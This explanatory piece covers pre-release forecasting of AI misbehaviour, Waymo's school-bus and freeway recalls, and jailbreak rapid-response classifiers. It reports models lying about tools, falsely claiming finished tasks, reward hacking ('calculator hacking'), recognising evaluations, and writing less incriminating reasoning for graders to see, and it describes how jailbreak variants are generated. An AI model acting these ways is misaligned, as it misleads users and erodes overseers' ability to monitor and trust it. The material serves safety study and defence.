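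3. *Audit.* Run an automated search through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. *Freeze.* Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for every category, and record how often each occurs in the simulated replies. These rates are the forecast.
5. *Check.* After release, apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. The conversations were with four successive reasoning models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers left out enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from software that outside developers had built on the models. They tracked 20 categories, using a language model as the grader. Eleven were kinds of harmful content,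 such as hate or advice on self-harm, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The team therefore completed the main forecasts without knowing the outcome, but after the model was in use.

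### What the simulation predicted well

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a standard test built from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They asked which method better predicted whether a kind of harmful content would become more or less common. Over the three releases, a rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these cases (92%) and the standard test in 7 (54%).

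Three of the standard test's six misses concerned extremist content. The test had found no failures of this kind in any of the four models, so it could not predict a change, yet the real rate rose 18-fold, fell 2.5-fold and then rose 5.6-fold. Even after the increases, the rate was no more than five in 100,000 replies, and a small clean test gives little information about rates that low. When small changes are also counted, the gap between the methods narrows to 20 correct predictions out of 27 against 16.

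Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are always about a hundred times as common as others, which almost any sensible forecast will reflect. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

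### Where it failed

The team's main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a simple forecast of no change. The results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine. This is encouraging because large changes matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows before release which categories will change. In a second registered comparison, the simulation predicted rates better than the Challenging Prompts did (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this result as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the calculation after seeing the results.

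| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation accurately predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which a forecast of no change would have missed. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

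In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn credit in training in ways its designers did not intend. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour the researchers knew of in this traffic. When they later ran the audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, they found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have learned of it from the audit before releasing the model. This is only weak evidence that the audit would catch other new behaviours, because calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

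To find the cause of the forecasting errors, the team had GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations it had already had with users. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the simulated environment or chance. The team also compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations, which showed the effect of changes in what users were asking.

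The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Tool responses are hard to simulate partly because they depend on things outside the conversation, such as what a web page contains that day. This presumably affects behaviours that involve misusing a browser. But Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulated replies went through different software from the live ones, which they have since fixed.

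### Simulating tools for agents

Tools are a bigger problem for agents, which edit files, run commands and send requests over networks. An unreleased model that could act on live systems during a simulation could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict, so the researchers had a second language model generate the tools' responses.

They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge, also a language model, was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random choice.

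### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and replaying real conversations also helps with this problem. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of the records from conventional tests. It seems to have identified the conventional tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

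The match was less close in a later simulation of agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mixture of models, so some of the gap may reflect differences between models rather than flaws in the simulation. In the test with a judge, the simulated sessions passed for real 42.6% of the time.

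Astra took 34 seriously misaligned actions in the replay, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model showed awareness of being tested, Astra still took about 57% fewer. The check is sensible but catches only suspicions that a model writes down. According to the same report, Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and puts less incriminating information in it. Graders rely on that reasoning to identify misaligned behaviour, so the measured rate could have fallen partly because the behaviour has become harder to see.

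Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran its own tests on Astra and found signs of awareness in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

### The detection floor and the limits of past traffic

OpenAI says that its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A sample of that size would contain, on average, one example of a behaviour that occurs at that rate, and reliably discovering a new kind of misbehaviour takes more than one. When they audited GPT-5.4's real traffic, the researchers assumed that they would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, the audit could rule out new behaviours only down to a rate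 of about one in 35,000.

Elicitation probabilities can reveal rarer failures than the simulation can, because a query can have a measurable chance of producing a behaviour that has not yet occurred. But researchers must first decide which behaviour to measure, whereas the simulation can find behaviours nobody thought of if they are common enough. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could deliberately sample riskier conversations and then correct for the oversampling, much as importance resampling does for aircraft.

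Both methods rely on future queries resembling the sample. If a company opens its chatbot to hospital staff for the first time, it has no past conversations of that kind to replay and no test queries to extrapolate from. The same is true when the company connects the chatbot to a new tool, or when an unprecedented disaster occurs.

The extrapolation formula applies to independent queries from a fixed source, so it doesn't cover a determined attacker who reads each refusal and chooses the next query accordingly. Such an attacker's chance of success can rise far faster than the formula predicts. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt. OpenAI's logs contain real attacks, but people aimed them at the weaknesses of an older model. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show what happens when the attacker tries again.

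An ordinary mismatch between the replayed conversations and real traffic seems to make forecasts less accurate. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and compared the results with real traffic in the GPT-5 series. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent OpenAI data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave less. Outside auditors, who can't see private logs, could therefore learn something from public data, at least about ordinary chat.

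### What the check after release adds

A one-off evaluation gives a failure rate but no evidence of whether it is right. Without the final check, OpenAI could have taken the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 as good news about calculator hacking. The check revealed the error, and replaying the model's own conversations revealed its source.

The simulation appears to have improved since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the simulated rates were within a median factor of 1.2 of the real ones for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also began comparing simulations of the new and old models, so that errors common to both would tend to cancel. A simulation of internal coding work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of the model's use inside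 the company found an increase of similar size.

Forecasts can be checked fairly only if the measurements stay the same, which is difficult while engineers are still improving them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, included forecasts but described the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By June the simulation had changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly compare those forecasts with what happened. Running the old version alongside the new one for a single release would probably have avoided this problem.

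Real rates also change while a model is in use. For the typical category, rates varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the variation during deployment. A check based on two weeks of traffic, as for GPT-5.4, can therefore make a forecast look better or worse than it was.

The check also cannot reveal a fault in the grading, because the same grader produces both numbers. If it misses half of a model's lies before release and half of them afterwards, the forecast will look accurate while the true rate is twice as high. People have to examine a sample of conversations themselves to find this out, including ones the grader passed.

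## Robotaxis and stopped school buses

A popular chatbot handles so many messages that its developers can often tell within days whether a failure has become rarer. Robotaxis meet any one kind of unusual situation much less often, so the same check can take months. In autumn 2025, a software update led some cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, to drive past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo finished installing a fix eight weeks after the first known event. A year later, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was still investigating whether the fix had worked.

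American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out while children get on or off. On an ordinary undivided road, drivers in both directions must stop and wait until the signals turn off.

### Waymo's learning cycle

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three kinds of model, all adapted from one large foundation model. The *driver* plans the car's path, the *simulator* generates artificial traffic and sensor readings, and the *critic* reviews driving and flags mistakes. The full-sized versions are too big to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate them. A separate validation layer in the car checks each planned path before the car follows it.

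Waymo improves its driving software through two loops. The inner loop runs entirely in simulation, where the software is trained with rewards and penalties for its actions. The outer loop starts with driving on real roads.

1. The critic searches records of real trips for poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better ways of handling those situations and adds them to the training data.
3. The retrained driver goes through simulated tests, and the critic checks that the mistakes are gone.
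4. Waymo releases the new version once its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

This is the response loop described earlier, with much of the work automated. The cars all receive new versions from the company and don't change their own weights as they drive.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the critic examines the millions of miles the fleet drives each week and tens of billions more in simulation. Waymo argues that without a strong critic the driver would risk "grading its own homework". But the critic and the driver come from the same foundation model, so they may make the same mistakes. If the foundation model misreads an unusual set of bus lights, the driver may pass the bus and the critic may find nothing wrong.

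In 2026, Waymo added a world model, a simulator that can generate events its fleet has never encountered. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos to produce interactive 3D scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

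Engineers can control a scene by describing it in words, by rearranging the road and the traffic, or by changing what the Waymo car does. The last option lets them see what would have happened on a recorded trip if the car had behaved differently. The announcement includes no measurement of whether practice in invented scenes reduces failures on the road. Someone also has to think of the scene first, whereas adaptive stress testing searches for dangerous conditions automatically.

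The school bus failure did not need an exotic scene. Stopped school buses are an everyday sight, and what had changed was the software.

### A regression in the August 2025 release

Waymo gave the fullest account of the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers fill in when they recall a product. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release on August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

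The rule about priority vehicles had existed before without causing this behaviour, so the fault was a regression. It came from an interaction between two parts of the software, each of which might have passed a test on its own. A differential search, which compares the new version with the old one, is well suited to finding such faults. The recall report gives no details of the tests that the August release passed.

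| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Waymo issues the release that contains the fault |
| September 22 | First known event |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo decides on an urgent fix |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| December 2 | Waymo decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

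In the first known event, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's monitoring detected this, but engineers did not connect it with the fault until later.

On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. It is unclear from the filings whether this was the same event. A media report about the Atlanta incident prompted the investigation that NHTSA opened in October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

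At that pace, the fleet drove about 18 million miles in the nine weeks between the broad release and the end of the repair. Waymo attributes 12 traffic citations to the fault, or about one per 1.5 million miles. NHTSA estimated the fleet at 2,000 cars, so a typical car drove 1,000 miles a week. At that rate, it would have gone almost 30 years between citations.

A test of ordinary driving would therefore have had to be enormous to reveal the fault. But the failure may have been much more common per stopped bus than per mile. If it happened at one stopped bus in 100, a test with 300 simulated stopped buses would have had a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

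In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. Thirty-eight days after the first known event, on October 30, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule. The fix stops the software from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for the bus. The same release made other changes to how cars behave around school buses, so it is hard to attribute any later improvement to the fix alone.

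### More violations in Austin

Austin's school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses, which made it unusually good at catching violations. The cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

Waymo had written to the district on November 5 about its software updates. Austin ISD's reply of November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), complained of five violations since that letter. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

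These five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than they appear, because the cars involved may still have had the old software. All five happened by November 14, three days before Waymo finished installing the fix. The district had little reason to suspect this, since it understood the November 5 letter to mean that the updates were already in place.

Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* describes a violation on December 1. It came two weeks after the rollout ended and is better evidence that a problem remained. The next day, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, and the cars don't have to go to a garage. Waymo owned all 3,067 vehicles and had already updated them in November. Unlike the makers of some other high-risk systems, it had not needed advance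 approval for the update.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving vehicles for about 30 years, counts the recall as a second failed attempt to fix the fault. This seems to be a mistake, because the remedy in the recall report is the November update.

Koopman's doubts about the official explanation are more convincing. The recall describes cars that had stopped, or were stopping, and then set off again. Koopman writes that in many of the videos, the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation, made a similar observation in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo also attributes only 12 citations to the fault, although the Austin district alone had recorded 19 violations by the date of the last citation. Some violations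 may not have led to citations, but others may have had a different cause that the fix did not address.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two cars. Waymo said it was collecting data on light patterns and conditions. Such a test can show whether a car recognises the signals on a parked bus, but not how it will behave in moving traffic. Hafezizadeh said that two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the district's total had reached 24.

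Waymo declined to stop driving during bus hours. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

At least one later violation did not involve a car trying to clear the way. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began its own investigation of the Austin incidents. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't enforce its recommendations. Its preliminary findings are in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

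Just before 8 a.m. on January 12, a school bus stopped on a five-lane road to pick up children. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the worker answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The Waymo car then passed the bus, followed by the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

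The software had stopped the car correctly, but a person's mistake set it moving again. The November fix could not have prevented this, because it changed only how the software handled its own predictions. Involving a person is a common way to contain faults, but that person's mistakes can cause new failures.

The preliminary report does not explain the worker's answer, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Whatever the reason, a single "No" was probably too little to justify driving on, because a car that leaves too soon may hit a child, while waiting unnecessarily holds up traffic for a few minutes. Waymo could require a second worker to confirm the answer, or keep the car stopped while its own sensors detect a stop arm.

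NHTSA had already asked about this weak point. On December 3, 2025, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, it told Waymo to explain the role of remote workers and the criteria for deciding when a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus.

The NTSB is also investigating other violations in Austin, including one on January 14 that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on March 25. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* puts the expected wait for a final report at 12 to 24 months, so it is unlikely to appear before 2027.

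### Did the fix work?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency is also investigating what caused these later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and was still open later in November.

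Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) carries the reply and notes that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. None of the reports describes an injury in these incidents. (NHTSA is separately investigating a collision in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.)

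Both statements could be true. The later incidents may all have happened between November 2025 and March 2026, and further changes may then have prevented more. NHTSA's public summary does not give the incidents' dates.

The fix could have helped even if most of the incidents happened after it, because the period after it was much longer than the period before it, and the fleet was probably driving more. The following invented example includes both of these differences.

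| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| School weeks | 8 | 36 |
| Miles driven per week | 2 million | 3 million |
| Incidents | 12 | 18 |
| Incidents per school week | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Incidents per million miles | 0.75 | 0.17 |

In this example, 60% of the incidents come after the fix, yet the rate per mile has fallen by 78%. Raw counts can also make a fix look more effective than it was. Waymo's months without a citation include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

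The best denominator for a violation rate would be the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked for this figure for each vehicle in December 2025, but its public summary of the query does not include it. Even with that number, the count of incidents would depend on whether someone notices and reports them. Cameras and public attention make reports more likely, and a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation, as happened in the first known event.

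The Austin figures have fewer of these problems because they come from the same district and the same cameras. The district recorded 19 violations in about 12 and a half weeks, and five more between the end of the rollout and mid-January. Excluding the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays, the second period had roughly five and a half school weeks, so the old rate would have produced about eight violations. If the rate had not changed, the chance of five or fewer would have been almost 20%. The district's figures through mid-January therefore suggested some improvement but were also compatible with no improvement.

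#### How long a quiet period has to be

If events happen independently at an average rate of λ a week, the chance of seeing none in t weeks is e^(−λt). Suppose there was one event a week before a fix.

| Quiet weeks since the fix | Chance of this if the rate has not changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 2% |

If violations happen once a week on average, it takes three weeks without one before chance alone becomes a poor explanation for their absence. This is the rule of three again, applied to weeks instead of trials. At the rate Austin had recorded, 1.5 violations a week, two weeks without one would be enough. At one violation a month, it would take three months.

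A partial improvement takes much longer to confirm. If the fix cuts the rate from one event a week to one every two weeks, there will be about six events instead of 12 over 12 weeks. If the rate hadn't changed, the chance of six or fewer would be a little under 5%, so the company would typically need a whole school term to be reasonably sure that anything had changed.

These have to be school weeks with about the same amount of driving. The old rate is also uncertain. It may be too high because companies tend to act after an unusually bad period, in which case some of the later drop in the rate would have happened anyway.

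#### Faster ways to check a repair

During the staged rollout, some of Waymo's cars had the new software while others still had the old version on the same school days. If Waymo chose at random which cars to update first, it could compare the two groups without holidays or traffic skewing the result. Twelve days would produce too few citations for this comparison, but rather than wait for more, Waymo could also count smaller mistakes, such as any movement before the stop arm retracts. Leaving the faulty version on the road longer just to get better statistics would be hard to justify.

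Engineers can also test the known fault directly by replaying recorded incidents in the simulator with the new software and varying the position of the bus and the other traffic. Waymo reports that it validated the fix before release, so it may well have run such tests, but the recall report does not describe how the fix was tested.

Sorting incidents by cause also helps. If a car passes a bus because a remote worker gave a wrong answer, the incident counts against Waymo's service but is little evidence of whether the November update worked. A single total can make a successful repair look like a failure when other faults remain, or hide a failed repair if those faults become rarer.

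#### The comparison with human drivers

Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the report gives no figures. Hafezizadeh put the number of illegal passes by human drivers in Austin at a little over 7,000 a year, compared with 10,000 to 12,000 before the district installed its cameras.

Koopman compares Waymo's 24 violations with its fleet of about 200 cars in the city, a ratio of 12%, and estimates that the ratio for human drivers is about 1%. These ratios are per vehicle, and robotaxis spend much more of the day on the road than private cars, so the ratios don't show whether robotaxis or human drivers are worse. If a robotaxi drives ten times as much as a private car while the buses are running, most of the gap disappears.

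A police official quoted by Koopman said about 98% of the people who received a school bus citation in Austin during the first term did not receive a second. A robotaxi cannot learn from its own citation in this way, but once the company finds the right repair, it can update every car within days.

### Narrowing the operating scope first

Waymo responded differently to two other faults in 2026, restricting where and when its cars could drive and leaving the permanent repair for later.

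On April 20, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places where higher-speed roads were likely to flood. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles, on May 6.

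The affected versions go back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years before a flood on a fast road exposed it. The world model's flooded cul-de-sac is a related scene, but a car that handles deep water correctly on a quiet street may still fail to stop for it at higher speed.

The second recall concerned construction zones on freeways. On April 11 and 19, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo began reviewing these events on April 20 and then restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

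Despite those improvements, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction on May 18. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it could find and address the root causes. On June 17 it filed the recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles, and promised a software remedy later.

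Seven similar failures in one day also show why the formula for quiet weeks can be too optimistic. Cars with the same software may make the same mistake at the same place, so their failures are not independent. The failures then come in clusters with longer gaps between them, which makes three quiet weeks weaker evidence than if the failures were independent.

#### What a restriction buys and costs

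The main benefit of a restriction is speed. Waymo took 56 days after the first known school bus event to update its whole fleet, but it restricted driving on flood-prone roads within a day. Its engineers could then work on a repair without exposing more people to the danger. A restriction also protects against related faults that nobody has found yet, if they occur in the same places or conditions.

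The suspension Austin proposed would have stopped service for eight hours and ten minutes each school day, including both rush hours. Some passengers would instead have travelled with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. Waymo says its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. If that is right, a general suspension could have shifted some of the risk to trips with human drivers.

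That argument is much weaker against a smaller restriction. Koopman points out that school districts publish their bus stops and times, and that Austin also has a bus-tracking app. Waymo could have used this information to route cars away from active stops, or programmed the cars to treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading children. Rerouting would have reduced encounters but not eliminated them, because buses run late and a map is easier to update for a closed road than for a moving vehicle.

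The case for such a restriction was strongest between October 30 and November 17. Waymo knew about the fault by then and had decided it was urgent, but many of its cars still had the old software. Five of the Austin violations happened in this period. Avoiding bus stops for two and a half weeks would have been a fairly minor disruption compared with the possible injury to a child.

A restriction also makes it harder to tell whether the software has improved. If cars no longer drive through freeway construction zones, a month without failures there shows only that they stayed away, and the outer learning loop receives no new examples. Before lifting the restriction, the company has to rely on simulation, closed tracks, or cars with a trained driver behind the wheel.

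Lifting the restriction should therefore count as a new release, even if the software has not changed that week. In Phoenix, Waymo had addressed the kind of closure its cars missed, but the next failures happened in another city and had a partly different cause. It would be safer to reopen a few roads first, with people ready to take over, and to decide beforehand how many construction zones the cars must drive through correctly before the rest of the fleet returns.

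## Retraining a safeguard classifier after a new jailbreak

The failures behind Waymo's recalls were accidental, but some people deliberately look for rare failures in language models and share what they find. A jailbreak is an input crafted to make a language model give help it is meant to refuse. Once someone posts a jailbreak online, thousands of people can copy it, so an extremely rare failure may become common within a week.

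Researchers have tried to build defences that withstand every jailbreak, but attackers broke many of them within hours of release. In November 2024, Peng and colleagues instead proposed rapid response, in which developers wait for a new jailbreak to appear, generate many variants of it, and quickly retrain the safeguard classifier that screens messages to the main model.

### From one example to thousands

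In its strongest form, the method works as follows.

1. *Observe.* Developers obtain at least one jailbreak that worked.
2. *Multiply.* A language model writes up to 1,000 variants, which keep the approach of the original but ask for other harmful things.
3. *Balance.* Developers mix the 5,000 to 6,000 resulting attacks with an equal number of harmless prompts, so that the classifier learns to tell them apart.
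4. *Retrain.* The classifier goes through this mixture once.
5. *Recalibrate.* Developers reset the threshold so that the system refuses as many of the harmless training prompts as it did before.

Peng and colleagues compared five methods, which all start from generated variants but use them differently.

| Method | How it uses the variants |
|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the classifier on them, as above |
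| Regex | A language model writes text patterns that match the attacks, and any match blocks a message |
| Embedding | Converts messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and fits a simple statistical classifier to those |
| Guard few-shot | Leaves the classifier's weights alone but shows it the five known attacks most similar to each new message |
| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder of the main model's principles to the user's message |

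"Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples" tested defences against six attack strategies on three language models. Each defence was given a few successful examples of each strategy, then tested on new attacks of the same kind and on variants unlike the examples. With one example per strategy, guard fine-tuning, which retrains the classifier that screens inputs, cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on attacks of the same kind and more than 15 on the unseen variants. The result on unseen variants is more useful because attackers change a technique once it stops working.

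Refusals of harmless requests rose modestly in a test on real conversations, so resetting the threshold on the training prompts evidently did not carry over completely to real use.

Without variants, guard fine-tuning left an average attack success rate of 12% across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% with the maximum number. The researchers had repeated the original example to keep the training set the same size, so the gain came from the variety of examples rather than their number. Variants roughly halved the attack success rate for the regex and embedding methods. The defence prompt did better than guard fine-tuning when there were no variants, but hardly improved with more of them.

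The quality of the model that wrote the variants mattered less. Going from the weakest generator (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) cut the attack success rate under guard fine-tuning by about 40%, though the decline was not steady, and did little for the other methods. Some variants were also faulty. One was supposed to request bomb-making instructions but instead asked how to build an emergency warning signal from household materials. If developers label that as an attack, they teach the classifier to block a harmless question.

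These results are two years old. The classifier was small, and the benchmark did not include attackers who knew how the defence worked and designed their attacks to evade it. Peng and colleagues called this an open problem.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic had already been working on constitutional classifiers, which suit this approach. It trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of written rules about what to allow and block. For instance, the rules might allow the main model to help with college chemistry homework but not with making restricted chemicals. Developers can change a classifier by editing the rules or adding examples of a new attack, then retraining it. The first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

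Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company combined these classifiers with rapid response. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The report focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work for most questions in a dangerous field.

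Anthropic looks for new attacks in several ways. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Contractors watch public forums and black markets. Larger classifiers, too slow to run during conversations, search them afterwards. Anthropic also runs these classifiers on the bounty participants' conversations, which contain known attacks, to measure how many attacks the classifiers miss.

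| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Building a new classifier | 30–40 minutes |
| Evaluating it | 1–2 hours |
| A complete fix, if adjusting the classifier is enough | Often 1–10 days |
| A fix that needs a new kind of defence | Weeks to months |

Retraining takes up very little of a ten-day response, so a faster training method would hardly shorten it. Earlier reports of the jailbreak or a quicker release of the retrained classifier would.

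To test the method, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from an earlier attack exercise and split them by date. It generated variants of the attacks in the first half, trained a new classifier on those variants, and tested it on the second half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Splitting by date is more realistic than splitting at random, because a real classifier faces attacks that come after its training data. But the attackers in the second half were still working against the old classifier, so they had no chance to respond to the new one. The same people could also have contributed to both halves, so the classifier may have learned their habits. If each half contained 8,000 prompts, about 42 attacks still worked, and a persistent attacker would concentrate on those.

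### False alarms and computing costs

In the same test, false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on sets of advanced science questions, such as the biology set GPQA-bio. Anthropic thought this was probably because the classifier had begun blocking more general biology, and proposed adding harmless advanced biology to the training data.

An average over all traffic can hide this kind of damage. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is about advanced biology. If the classifier blocks an extra 3.6% of those messages, the overall refusal rate rises by only 0.0036 percentage points. Almost nobody except biologists would notice, so developers need to measure false alarms separately for each subject.

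The first constitutional classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased computation by about 23%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced both. The main change was to judge the model's answer together with the question, since some harmful answers look harmless on their own. To save computation, a lightweight first stage screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In the final design, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computed while writing its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier.

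To test each design, the researchers had people try to get answers to eight dangerous questions. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
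| Question and answer judged together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

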